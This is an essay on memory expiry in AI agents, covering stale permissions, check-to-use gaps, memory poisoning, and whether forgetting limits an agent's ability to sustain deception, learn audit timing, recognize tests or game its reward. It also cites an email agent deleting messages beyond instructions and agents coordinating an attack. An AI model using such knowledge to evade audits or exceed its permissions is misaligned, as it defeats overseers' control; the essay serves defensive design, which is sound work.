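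Gray and Cheriton proposed a stronger arrangement for shared files, called a lease, which guarantees that for a fixed term nobody will change the file without the approval of whoever holds the copy. In their example, a workstation takes out a 10-second lease on a program. If it runs the program again after 5 seconds, it can use its own copy without checking with the server. After 10 seconds it has to check. Anyone who installs a new version must wait for every leaseholder's approval or, if a leaseholder is unreachable, for its lease to run out. The copy is therefore correct for the whole term, as long as the clocks are accurate. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the workstation may go on using its copy after the lease has expired on the server.

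To choose how long a lease should last, they modelled reads and writes as random events with constant rates. If a workstation reads at rate R and the lease lasts t, one check covers an average of 1 + Rt reads. In a trace from a system called V, the rate was 0.864 reads a second. At that rate, a 10-second lease cut checking traffic to about 10% of what checking every read would require. Total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with a lease that never expires, so a longer lease could reduce it only slightly more. Real reads came in bursts, which made short leases perform better than the model predicted.

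The same method improves on both options for the deployment agent. The agent can check the permission when it is about to deploy, but skip the check if it made one within the last T days. If deployments come at random times, the cost is

cost per day ≈ (c + krhT²/2) / (T + 1/r)

With the costs from the first example, the best T is 0.57 days (about 14 hours). The total cost is then 1.3 units a day, compared with 2.1 for scheduled refresh and 2.0 for checking every time. The agent makes no checks on days when it doesn't deploy, and one check covers a burst of deployments in a single afternoon.

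Gray and Cheriton extended leases to permissions, since a workstation that reopens a file from its own copy also needs to know that the user may open it. But a lease makes anyone who wants to make a change wait. That delay is tolerable when someone installs a new version of a program, but not when a manager withdraws deployment rights during an outage. The deployment service should apply her decision immediately, and expiry should clear the old permission from the memory of any agent that wasn't notified.

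Access tokens commonly provide that backstop. A token is a credential that a service accepts as proof of permission until a stated time, after which the holder has to obtain a new one. If the service checks only the token's signature and end time, it will keep accepting the token until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the permission sooner. With a one-hour token, the withdrawal therefore takes effect after at most an hour. Checking with the issuer at every use nearly eliminates this delay but requires an extra message each time.

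*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents, recommends this kind of permission in place of general-purpose credentials. Each permission would name the resource, the allowed operation, any limits on values and an expiration, and its issuer could renew or revoke it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) ties expiry to an event. In its example, a coding agent starts with access to one source file and requests access to a second when the task requires changing it. The monitoring software grants the access and revokes it afterwards. An event is often a better limit than a fixed time, because nobody knows beforehand how long a subtask will take. The deployment permission could similarly end when the release the manager had in mind goes out.

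### The gap between checking and acting

Even if an agent checks a permission just before acting, the permission can change before the action happens. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied it in language-model agents, which often read something with one tool call and act on it with the next. They found that 56 of 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks contained a step that could go wrong if the data changed between calls.

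In the messaging tasks, the average gap between the two calls was 1.70 seconds, because the model had to interpret the first result before making the second call. Merging the calls into one tool cut the gap to 0.07 seconds. Two other defences were less effective. Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and an automatic detector caught only 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent planned.

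A gap of 1.70 seconds hardly matters for ordinary changes. If a permission changes every 90 days on average, the chance that it changes within that gap is about one in 4.6 million, compared with about 4% for an entry that is four days old. Checking at each use therefore removes almost all accidental staleness. The remaining risk comes mainly from attackers, who can time a change to fall inside the gap, and from pages that change constantly. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study that found this problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent plans an action and before it acts.

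Slow operations further widen the gap between checking a permission and the action taking effect. If the agent checks its permission and starts a deployment at noon, but the manager withdraws permission at 12:05, the check is out of date when the new version goes live at 12:20. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes two remedies for calls that are still in progress when a permission ends. The system can establish the order of the call and the withdrawal before the call takes effect, or it can check the permission again at the moment the call takes effect. Only the deployment service can do either reliably, because it controls when the new version goes live.

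### A permission and the agent's belief about it

The entry "I may deploy without sign-off until Friday" records what the agent believes. The actual permission comes from the manager's decision, and the company may also have written it into the deployment service's rules. The danger of a stale entry depends on whether the service enforces the deadline. If the service rejects deployments without sign-off after Friday, the agent loses a few seconds on a failed call. If it accepts any deployment from the agent's account, the entry is the only control, so deleting it on time is very important.

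*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) treats memory as part of an agent's authorization policy. The title refers to cases in which an agent's own records make a forbidden action look permitted, without any attacker. In the paper's tests, agents acted on a false permission in memory in 99.0% of trials. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that the software should check an entry's validity when the agent reads it, since some memory systems mark a rule as revoked and still return it.

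An agent's own actions can also make a permission look newer than it is. When Cerruti and colleagues fed agents' action logs back into memory, the models that maintained the memory created 171 permission records supported only by those logs, compared with 4 in a control condition. A log line such as "deployed without sign-off on Thursday" could become a new permission with a new date. To prevent this, the expiry clock should run from the manager's decision, and only the manager should be able to restart it.

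In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish permission from belief. They represent the real permissions as a set R of pairs, where (Alice, database) is in R only if Alice may use the database. In their hypothetical example, a malicious document states that Alice has temporary administrator privileges for all databases, and the agent stores this statement. When Alice later asks for data, the agent retrieves the statement and acts as if (Alice, database) were in R, although it never was.

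Expiry would help here only if it removed the entry before Alice's request. The staleness formula can't give a safe lifetime, because the entry was false from the first day. Enforcement helps if the database checks Alice's own rights. If the agent connects with its own, broader credentials, the database can enforce its rules correctly and still accept the request, which leaves the decision about Alice to the agent's memory. Security researchers call this failure the confused deputy.

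An outdated belief that an action is forbidden usually only delays or prevents work. If a manager lifts a ban on Friday deployments and the agent doesn't learn of it, the agent holds Friday's releases until Monday. But this error can last longer than a mistaken belief that an action is allowed, which the agent discovers when the service refuses its attempt. An agent that thinks deployment is banned never tries, so it doesn't find out that it's wrong. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) found that models with a limited number of checks rarely used one on a remembered prohibition, and usually went on obeying it after it was withdrawn. Remembered prohibitions therefore need scheduled checks, because ordinary use won't expose the outdated ones.

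Deleting a prohibition when a timer runs out is riskier than deleting a permission, because the agent may then assume it is free to act, whereas an agent that loses a permission has to ask again. Cerruti and colleagues cite an incident from February 2026 in which an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting, because the software had condensed the agent's context to save space. The agent deleted more than 200 messages that its owner had only asked it to review. A safer design makes the agent ask whenever it has no entry covering an action, and puts that rule in the software that carries out the agent's actions, where neither a timer nor a summary can remove it.

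## The argument that forgetting limits risky self-knowledge

Unlike stale permissions and addresses, some entries are risky because they are accurate. For example, an agent with a correct note of when the company's auditors visit could behave well on those days and differently on others. Deleting the note might make the agent safer, even though it would remove correct information.

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, sets out most of the reasoning behind this idea. His subject is episodic memory, the agent's record of its own past. With automatic expiry added as a last step, the argument runs as follows:

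1. An agent that remembers its own actions can keep a deception consistent, learn its own limits and situation, and learn when audits come.
2. Facts about its own past exist in few places outside its memory.
3. People who control the memory can therefore keep these facts from the agent more easily than any other knowledge.
4. A timer that deletes old entries would do this automatically.

DeChant proposes that users should be able to delete memories of particular episodes, and that agents should be unable to edit their own memories. He does not propose that memories expire on a timer. He acknowledges that many of the risks he describes had not yet appeared in deployed models, and that some readers may find them speculative.

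### What an agent gains by remembering its actions

Suppose the deployment agent skips the tests on Monday and tells its manager that they passed. On Thursday she asks which test took longest. To keep its story consistent, the agent has to remember what it did and what it told her. DeChant points out that some lies need no memory, since an agent could deny every accusation, but that a deception with several stages is hard to sustain without memory.

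As evidence he cites an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, who put GPT-4 under pressure to do something illegal in a simulation. The model deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But a scratchpad lets a model reason as well as consult a record, so the difference may have little to do with memory. Expiry would also disrupt only deceptions that last longer than the expiry period, so a 30-day TTL would not affect a lie that has to be maintained for three days.

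DeChant's claim that agents learn their own limits from experience has more direct support. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model had an even chance of being able to do each one. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The earlier contracts and their results stayed in the model's context.

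By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. Every model remained overconfident, even after failing half the time.

Comparing the first contract with the ninth roughly shows what an agent would lose by forgetting its history. GPT-4.1 would lose almost nothing. Sonnet 3.5 would become more reckless, because it had learned to earn more by accepting fewer contracts, without getting better at telling which tasks it could do. But Barkan and colleagues also warn that a model that accurately predicts its own success could deliberately fail a test by a chosen margin, or try to evade oversight only when it is likely to succeed. Their experiment took place within one session, with the models' hidden reasoning switched off, so it tests learning from experience but not learning through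 a memory store.

### Recognizing tests and predicting audits

Situational awareness is a model's ability to connect its general knowledge to its own circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. DeChant argues that a model without episodic memory can have only very limited situational awareness.

That claim seems too strong for recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The models judged from the transcript text, with no record of earlier tests.

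Training can also make a model more likely to notice tests. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. That change is in the model's weights, so deleting stored memories would not reverse it. However, Li and colleagues asked their models directly, so they measured whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not how often it would consider the question unprompted.

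Memory matters more for predicting when an audit will come. DeChant's example is an agent that learns patterns in the timing or content of safety audits and uses them to evade the audits. If audits come at a fixed interval and the system deletes each entry before that interval has passed, the agent never holds records of two audits at once, so it can't work out the interval from its store. With a 30-day TTL, the store holds records of at most one quarterly audit, but of four or five weekly audits, which is enough to reveal the pattern.

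Even one record would let the agent predict audits if that record stated the schedule. A simpler defence is for auditors to vary their dates, which leaves the agent no pattern to learn, however much it remembers. Repeated content is harder to hide, because a single old record may be enough for the agent to recognize a reused test. A TTL shorter than the gap between audits would delete that record before the next audit, but the agent might still recognize the test from its wording.

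No published study appears to have measured whether expiry makes an agent less aware of tests or of its own situation, so the claim that it does is based on argument. A study could give the same agent a mix of audits and ordinary jobs under several TTLs, then ask it which kind of job it was doing and when it expected the next audit.

### Old episodes as examples

DeChant describes two risks that don't require the agent to deceive anyone. An agent may retain private information, for instance when someone uses a household robot to spy on other people in the home. It may also imitate a remembered episode that it misunderstood. In his example, a robot sees its owner borrow sugar from the apartment next door. When the owner later asks it to bake cookies, the robot goes in there to take sugar, because it never understood that the owner had first asked permission.

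A timer would limit both risks. After 30 days the robot would have no record of the visit to copy, and a spy who gained access to its memory would find a month of family life instead of several years.

DeChant adds that a set of recalled episodes could act like a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to abandon its safety training. He bases this on experiments in which researchers placed several hundred examples of unwanted behaviour in a model's context. Expiry reduces the number of stored episodes, but only the episodes that the software retrieves enter the model's context. If the software always retrieves the ten most relevant entries, the context may contain just as many bad examples even when the store is smaller.

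### Where else an agent can find its past

DeChant concludes that an agent's past would be the easiest information to keep from it, if developers manage memories as he suggests. Removing facts from a model's weights doesn't yet work reliably. An agent with internet access can look up anything public, including skills that its developers left out of its training, but its own history is much less widely available.

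However, an agent that works in an office leaves traces of its past in many places. The deployment agent's commands are in a log, its changes are in the code repository, and its messages are in the manager's inbox. If the system deletes the memory entry about leaving out the test log, the agent can still open 30 old review requests and see that reviewers sooner approved the ones without a log.

An agent without a memory store can still infer some of what it did if it finds its old work, and experimenters have to guard against this. In its controlled runs, *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark of assistants that work over many sessions, switched off the built-in memory tools of the OpenClaw agent system and instructed the agent not to use workspace files as a substitute. The state of the applications still carried over between sessions, so an object that the agent had changed or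 used up stayed that way.

Operators could respond by clearing the workspace and restricting access to logs. This works for temporary files, but a deployment agent needs the code repository. DeChant's point is therefore stronger for what an agent noticed than for what it did. For example, the memory store may be the only record of the agent's suspicion that an odd request on 3 March was an audit. The commands it ran that day are probably recorded in several places, and if a company publishes an incident report, part of the agent's past is also available online.

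### From deletion by users to a timer

DeChant proposes four principles for the design of episodic memory:

- Users should be able to interpret the memories, for example by reading them or asking questions about them.
- Users should be able to add and delete memories.
- The memories should be in a format that users can isolate and detach from the rest of the system.
- Agents should not be able to edit their memories.

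The strongest reason to add a timer is that users must find risky entries before they can delete them. Few people would read thousands of notes to check whether one describes the audit schedule. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) also describes deletion on request as largely unaddressed for agents built on language models, and introduces a benchmark of 50 long dialogues and 1,742 questions to test it. The benchmark also checks whether the rest of the memory survives, since an agent could otherwise pass by deleting everything.

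An expiry timer removes a stored audit schedule without anyone having to notice it, but it selects memories by age rather than content. A manager reading the store could delete the audit schedule and keep a lesson about backups. A 30-day expiry limit would keep both memories for 30 days and then delete them.

A fixed TTL is compatible with DeChant's rule against editing by agents if the memory software runs the clock and the agent can't change an entry's date, because the agent then has no influence over how long an entry lasts. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* distinguishes time-based forgetting, which depends only on when an entry was created, from frequency-based forgetting, which keeps the entries that an agent retrieves often. Only time-based forgetting clearly meets the rule.

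If accessing a memory renews it, the agent has indirect control over which memories it keeps. An agent that searches its store for "audit" every morning will keep renewing its notes on audits, so they never expire, whether or not it means to protect them.

Some designs give an agent direct control over deletion. *Deep Research* describes Memory-R1, a framework that trains a memory-manager agent to decide when to delete entries. DeChant objects to this because of the risk of reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. An agent rewarded for results it reports from memory may find it easier to alter the memory than to improve the results. A fixed timer prevents the agent from deleting a failure on purpose, but the failure still disappears once it is old enough.

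### Relearning the strategy

Deleting the note about test logs leaves the reviewers as they were. They still approve faster when the log is missing, so an agent that forgets the trick has the same incentive to discover it again. Suppose it takes L days on average to do so after the entry expires, and the TTL is T days. If using the strategy neither renews the entry nor creates a new one, the agent has the strategy in its store for a share of the time equal to

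T / (T + L)

| Average time to rediscover | TTL of 7 days | TTL of 30 days | TTL of 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 30 days | 19% | 50% | 75% |
| 365 days | 2% | 8% | 20% |

These shares are calculated from the assumed times, not measured in an experiment. They suggest that expiry does little against a trick the agent keeps rediscovering in its daily work, but much more against knowledge it gained by a rare accident, such as an audit schedule that a colleague once pasted into the wrong message.

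When an agent can easily rediscover a trick, the remedy is to change the incentive. If reviewers reject every request that lacks a test log, the trick stops working, and the agent's memory of it does little harm. Until reviewers do this, expiry can still interrupt the agent's use of the trick, though only briefly when rediscovery takes three days. Each rediscovery also gives reviewers another chance to notice what the agent is doing.

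### Old content under a new date

Suppose the memory software writes a summary of the store every Sunday, partly from the previous summary, and gives it that day's date. If the first summary includes the note that reviewers approve faster without the log, later ones may repeat it. Under a 30-day TTL the original note disappears after a month, but the strategy can last indefinitely in a summary that is never more than a week old.

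*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes the same mechanism as a source of errors. In the systems it covers, each update rewrites the results of earlier updates, and small mistakes compound. It did not test expiry dates, but rewriting that carries a mistake forward could also carry forward a risky strategy. Cerruti and colleagues found that permissions similarly reappeared as new records supported only by the agents' own action logs.

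One solution is to give a summary the expiry date of its oldest source. A summary written on day 28 from a note written on day 0 would expire on day 30, when the note does. This rule is safe but wasteful, because it also deletes the summary's 27 days of newer material. Alternatively, the software can write each summary only from original entries that haven't expired, never from an earlier summary. That takes more computation but doesn't lose recent material.

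Doing without summaries may reduce an agent's performance less than expected. In one comparison in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, agents reached 43.2% accuracy when a model kept rewriting their memory in place and 76.6% when they kept the raw records of their attempts. Raw records also keep their own dates, which makes an expiry timer easier to enforce.

Neither solution covers an agent that writes its own notes. On day 29 it may retrieve the old strategy, use it, and write a new note recording in different words that the review went quickly without the log. The software could give the new note the oldest date of any entry in the context at the time, but most notes would then get an old date and expire almost as soon as the agent wrote them.

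### Warnings and reports

DeChant suggests that users might give an agent records of undesirable actions so that it can recognize when it is about to repeat one. A timer would delete those records, along with the record of failures that made Sonnet 3.5 more careful about which contracts to accept. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025), a paper on privacy in agent memory, warns that forgetting based on time alone discards old information that the agent still needs.

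Exempting warnings from expiry works when people write them and store them separately. It works less well for the agent's own notes, because the software has to tell warnings from strategies. For example, it should keep "reviewers rejected the release when the log was left out" and let "reviewers approved the release faster when the log was left out" expire. The two sentences are so similar that a classifier might easily treat them alike.

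Forgetting also makes an agent harder to supervise. Much of DeChant's paper concerns the safety benefits of episodic memory. People can't watch everything an agent does, so they may have to rely on its records to learn what it did, which they need to know before they can explain why it did it. He also suggests that a government could inspect an agent's memories to check that nobody had put it to military use in breach of an agreement.

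Expiring an agent's memories to hide the audit schedule also removes records that auditors need. With quarterly audits, a 30-day TTL keeps the agent from remembering the previous audit, but it leaves auditors with memories from only the last 30 of the 90 days since their previous visit. Any TTL short enough to hide the interval between audits leaves part of that interval unrecorded. An agent that misbehaved early in the quarter could truthfully report that it had no memory of doing so.

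Operators can avoid the conflict by removing an entry from the agent's reach and keeping a copy that only people can read. DeChant's requirement that memories be detachable would make this practical. *SCM* (2026), which describes a memory system with built-in forgetting, recommends logging every forgetting decision and warns that someone could misuse forgetting to erase information selectively. The log needs to include the deleted text, because a record that an entry was deleted won't help an auditor much on its own. It also needs to be closed to the agent, which could otherwise still read what was deleted.

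A separate archive has two drawbacks. Auditors can no longer question the agent about older events and have to search the archive themselves or with another model. The archive also retains the private information that expiry was supposed to remove, so an operator who wants forgetting for both safety and privacy has to decide which records to keep and for how long.

### Days may be too slow

An expiry timer measured in weeks works only if risky knowledge accumulates slowly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents shared findings through an unsanctioned message board, not a memory store, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that began about three days after the board's first message.

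Operators could set the limit in jobs instead of days. An agent that handles 200 jobs a day completes 6,000 before a 30-day TTL removes its first entry, while an agent that handles one job a day completes 30. A limit of 100 jobs would treat both agents alike, but it would delete the faster agent's lesson about backups after half a day. It would also have no effect on messages between agents, which operators have to control by restricting what the agents can send and read.

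## Expiry rules in shipped memory products

Companies that sell memory for agents mostly measure a memory's age in days, and many leave expiry off until a customer sets a time limit. Their documentation is good evidence of what the software does at a given setting, but it doesn't include how many customers change the settings, so the defaults are the best available guide to how agents run in practice.

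### Timers that start switched off

Google's Memory Bank, a hosted memory store, is a different system from Zhong and colleagues' MemoryBank. According to Google Cloud's *Set up Memory Bank*, memories in the store never expire unless a developer sets an expiry time or a time to live (TTL). Once a memory expires, the agent can't retrieve it and the system deletes it. The countdown starts when the system creates a memory and restarts when the system updates that memory. Reading a memory doesn't restart the countdown.

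Restarting the TTL at each update is risky for permissions. Suppose a developer sets a TTL of four days, and the deployment agent stores its permission on Monday. On Wednesday the manager mentions the deployment again, and Memory Bank adds a detail to the entry, which moves the expiry from Friday to Sunday. A developer can keep updates from changing the expiry time by setting a TTL only for creation.

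Memory Bank can also supersede memories without a TTL. A language model compares new information with similar stored memories and decides whether to add, update or delete memories. By default, the system keeps earlier versions of a memory for 365 days, so the old staging address can remain on file after an update replaces it.

OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, added expiry for agent memories in version 3.8. OpenSearch's *Agentic memory retention* describes the feature as experimental and advises against using it in production. It is off by default, so memories accumulate indefinitely unless a developer sets an age limit, a limit on the number of entries, or both. An example in the documentation keeps up to 5,000 sessions for 90 days and caps long-term memory at 2,000 entries.

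An entry's age is counted from the last change to its content, so reading the entry doesn't reset its age. A daily job deletes expired entries, but searches still return them until the job runs. A permission that ends on Friday could therefore stay in use for almost another day.

The cap on entries is the closest any of these products comes to a limit measured in work instead of days. An agent that writes 100 long-term entries a day fills a 2,000-entry store in 20 days, while one that writes five a day takes 400 days. Once the store is full, each new entry displaces the one that has gone longest without a change. A developer can pin the lesson about backups to exempt it from both limits. Pinning doesn't reset its age, so the next job after someone unpins it may delete it.

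### AgentCore deletes the episode and keeps the conclusion

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running agents, has two kinds of memory. Short-term memory holds raw events, such as each message in a conversation, and long-term memory holds facts, preferences and summaries that the service extracts from those events, according to AWS's *Memory types*.

Raw events always expire in AWS's memory service. Its command-line tool requires developers to choose an expiry period from 3 to 365 days, according to *create-memory*. AWS's toolkit for defining infrastructure in code defaults to 90 days, according to *class Memory (construct)*.

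Long-term records have no built-in TTL. If the deployment agent leaves out the test log in March, the service may extract the strategy "reviewers approve faster when the test log is left out". The record of the March review then disappears by summer, but the strategy stays. This is nearly the opposite of what DeChant's argument supports, because the agent keeps the risky knowledge while auditors lose the record that would explain where it came from.

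To fill the gap, AWS's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory* publishes code for a workflow that customers can install. It runs every night at 2 a.m. UTC. First it deletes every record created more than 90 days ago. Then it scores the rest:

score = 0.4 × e^(−λa) + 0.35 × e^(−λb) + 0.25 × min(n/50, 1)

- a is the number of days since the service created the record.
- b is the number of days since the agent last accessed it.
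- n is the number of accesses, which stops counting at 50.
- λ is the decay rate, which the code calculates from a setting called pruneDays.

A language model merges records that score below 0.3, in batches of ten, and the workflow deletes the originals. AWS describes pruneDays, which defaults to 45, as roughly the number of days an unaccessed record takes to fall below the threshold. But the third term adds nothing to the score of a record with no accesses, so that score is at most 0.75 × e^(−λa). With the default setting, λ is 0.0268 and this maximum reaches 0.3 after 34 days.

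Together, the two rules can delete a record that the agent uses daily while keeping the content of an unused one. A record with 50 accesses that the agent still uses daily scores about 0.6 or more at any age, so the workflow never merges it, and the 90-day limit deletes it. The workflow merges an unused record after 34 days, and the merged record presumably gets a new creation date. It can then be merged again every 34 days and never reach the 90-day limit. The original wording of the risky strategy would disappear after three months, though the service might extract the strategy again from the next review. The lesson about backups could last until next year's migration if it survives about ten rewrites. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* found that this kind of rewriting compounds mistakes, and AWS warns that merging loses detail.

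The workflow may also miss some of the records an agent uses. It counts an access when the agent fetches a record with GetMemoryRecord. Searching by meaning uses a different operation, RetrieveMemoryRecords, which the published description doesn't include in the count. If the code works as described, the workflow could treat a record as idle even if an agent finds it by search and uses it every day.

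AWS recommends a different lifetime for each kind of memory: 30 to 60 days for summaries, 6 to 12 months for facts and preferences, and possibly no limit for procedures. The published code has only one TTL setting, so an unchanged installation deletes everything, including procedures, after 90 days. Following AWS's advice would keep the lesson about backups, but it would also keep the risky strategy, since both are procedures.

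AWS also suggests a pruneDays value for each type of agent, from 7 for a support bot to 180 for a legal adviser. With pruneDays at 180, an unused record would take 137 days to fall below the threshold, so the 90-day TTL would delete it first unless the customer also raised the TTL.

AWS supplies a set of test questions to ask the agent before and after a nightly run, and another model grades the answers. In the sample results, one answer's score rises from 0.82 to 0.85 and the other's falls from 0.74 to 0.71. Both pass, and the second would have passed even with a score of 0.60. Two answers are too few to show whether pruning helps, and neither question tests whether the agent has stopped relying on outdated memories.

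### GitHub's 28 days

GitHub Copilot's coding agents share a memory store. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced that the store was on by default for these individual plans and that memories expire after 28 days. Companies have to enable the store for their staff. This default expiry probably reaches more users than an optional TTL does, because individual users don't have to configure anything.

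Copilot stores facts about a repository, such as its build commands, and a user's personal preferences. GitHub deletes either kind of entry after 28 days without use. The timer may restart when Copilot successfully validates and uses an entry, but not when Copilot only retrieves it.

Agents validate a memory by checking its citations. In a post on the system's design, GitHub (2026) gives the example of a version number that has to match in three files. The agent stores this rule with the three file names and line numbers. Before a later agent applies the rule, it reads those lines. GitHub encourages the agent in its prompt to store a corrected version if the lines contradict the memory or no longer exist, and to store the memory again with a new date if it is useful and the lines support it.

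This comes close to the ideal rule for an environment fact, but the check depends on a model following its prompt. The check also covers only what Copilot can confirm from the code. The citation for a personal preference may be a quotation from the user, and Copilot judges for itself whether the preference still applies. The announcement's claim that stale context "is never used" is therefore too strong.

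GitHub tested the check by planting memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents caught the contradictions in every case, but does not say how many cases it tested. These contradictions were fairly easy to catch. A harder test would plant a false memory together with a misleading code comment that appears to support it.

GitHub also compared Copilot with and without memory in real use. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. The comparison supports having a memory store with citation checks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the 28-day limit. Doing that would require a third group whose memories never expired.

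An administrator can stop Copilot from storing and reading a repository's facts, but this doesn't delete existing facts, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). If a user asks Copilot to forget something, it directs them to where they can delete it.

Before Copilot had this store, developers wrote custom instruction files for it, and GitHub presents automatic memory as a way to reduce the work of maintaining them. Lines in a text file don't expire, so an outdated line stays until someone edits it. However, people can read the files, and version control usually records when each line last changed, so a team could use those dates to find old lines for review. A deleted line would still be in the repository's history.

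### Mem0's decay and its four cases

Mem0, which makes a memory store for agents, released a soft-forgetting feature called Memory Decay on 4 May 2026 (Mem0, 2026). It is off by default. When it is on and an agent searches the store, the software multiplies each candidate memory's relevance score by a factor between 0.3 and 1.5, depending on how recently and how often earlier searches returned that memory. According to Mem0's *Memory Decay*, every return counts, up to the 20 most recent, whether or not the agent found the memory useful.

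In Mem0, an idle memory with a factor of 0.3 ranks below a recently used one with a factor of 1.5 unless the idle memory is more than five times as relevant. An agent usually takes only the top few results, so a stale memory may not be returned even when it is the most relevant, although Mem0's launch post claims that stale memories "still come back when they're genuinely the best match".

Mem0's *Agent Memory Staleness* reports a comparison in which this happened. The company put the same eight memories in two projects and turned decay on in one of them. Twelve rounds of warm-up searches then gave some memories in that project a history of use. The test consisted of four questions:

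| Question | Right answer with decay off | Right answer with decay on |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred breakfast | rank 2, score 0.3136 | rank 1, score 0.4694 |
| Current project | rank 2, score 0.2935 | rank 1, score 0.4394 |
| Open support ticket | rank 1, score 0.3386 | rank 1, score 0.5070 |
| Penicillin allergy | rank 1, score 0.3179 | not in the top 5 |

Mem0 says decay moved the right memory to first place in three of four cases, but in one of those three, the support ticket was already first. In the fourth case, an article about the discovery of penicillin took first place because the warm-up searches had retrieved it repeatedly. An agent that read only the top five results would not have seen the allergy.

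The comparison is too small to estimate how often decay helps. The warm-up searches also largely determine the outcome, because they decide which memories have a history of use. In the first three cases, the current memories had that history. If an agent had been using the old breakfast preference every day, the same mechanism would have promoted the old preference.

Mem0 advises leaving decay off when a store consists mainly of facts that stay valid until someone revokes them, such as allergies, security credentials and compliance rules. It also warns that decay can't correct a fact that is still relevant but has become wrong, such as a previous employer. For those, it recommends comparing the dates of conflicting memories and working out which is current.

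Mem0 has a separate feature for facts with a known end date, *Memory Expiration*, which lets a developer set a date after which searches skip a memory. The memory stays in storage, and software can still retrieve it by ID. By default, memories have no date and never expire. Dates follow UTC and include the whole day, so a permission that ends on Friday stays searchable until 9 a.m. on Saturday in Tokyo. Mem0 also notes that malformed dates "fail open", so a permission with a garbled end date would presumably stay searchable.

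### The rules side by side

Infosys, an Indian technology company, uses a simpler rule in its Agentic Foundry. According to the company's *Time-To-Live (TTL) Implementation*, a daily job deletes a conversation's short- and long-term memory together once the conversation has been inactive for 30 days. An administrator can restore the records within 15 days of deletion.

| Product | Default lifetime | Clock runs from | Does reading renew it? | At expiry | Differs by kind of memory? |
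|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot Memory | 28 days | last validated use | only if validated and used | deletes | no |
| Google Cloud Memory Bank | none | creation or update | no | deletes | no, but can differ by operation |
| AWS AgentCore, raw events | 90 days in one toolkit | age of the event | no | deletes | applies only to raw events |
| AWS nightly workflow (optional) | 90 days, with merging of low scorers | creation | raises the score, doesn't extend the 90 days | deletes | recommended, but the code has one setting |
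| OpenSearch | none | last change of content | no | deletes at the next daily run | yes |
| Mem0 Memory Decay | off | recent retrievals | yes | ranks lower | no |
| Mem0 expiration date | none | fixed date | no | hides from search | set for each memory |
| Infosys Agentic Foundry | 30 days | last activity in the conversation | new activity does | deletes, restorable for 15 days | no |

LangGraph, a framework for building agents, leaves the question of renewal to the developer, since its store TTL has a refresh-on-read setting.

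Second-hand descriptions of these rules can be wrong. AWS's *Best practices*, a guide to agent memory on a different AWS service, says Mem0's decay removes irrelevant information over time, but Mem0's own documentation states that decay deletes nothing.

### The four entries under Copilot and Mem0

Copilot Memory and Mem0's decay differ the most. Copilot Memory deletes entries the agent doesn't use and checks the ones it does use, while Mem0's decay doesn't delete or check any. Suppose the deployment agent kept its four entries in each. It uses the permission, the address and the risky strategy daily, and needs the lesson once a year.

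Copilot Memory handles the staging address well if the address also appears in a configuration file. When the team moves the database on day 20 and edits the file, the next citation check fails and the agent stores the new address. If the team doesn't edit the file, the old citation still passes the check, and each use can restart the 28 days. In Mem0, the old address has 20 recorded retrievals by day 20, so it may outrank the new one. If each search returns both addresses, Mem0 records a retrieval for each, and the agent has to work out from the dates which is right.

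Copilot Memory deletes the lesson about backups after 28 days, eleven months before the next migration. Mem0 keeps the lesson but multiplies its ranking score by about 0.3. Recent notes about databases might then push it out of the top five results, as the article did to the allergy.

Neither rule handles the permission well by itself. Copilot can't confirm a manager's consent from the code, so it would have to store the permission as a preference and judge whether it still applies. The words "until Friday" would help, but the timer wouldn't remove the entry for at least 28 days. Mem0's decay would promote the permission because the agent uses it daily. An expiration date in Mem0 solves most of the problem if the software that writes the entry sets one.

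Copilot's check might stop the risky strategy, since reviewers' habits don't appear in the code either. But that would be a side effect, because the check tests whether a claim has support, and an agent could support the strategy by citing a review template that marks the test log as optional. In Mem0, daily use would promote the strategy just as it promotes the permission.

### Why companies offer expiry

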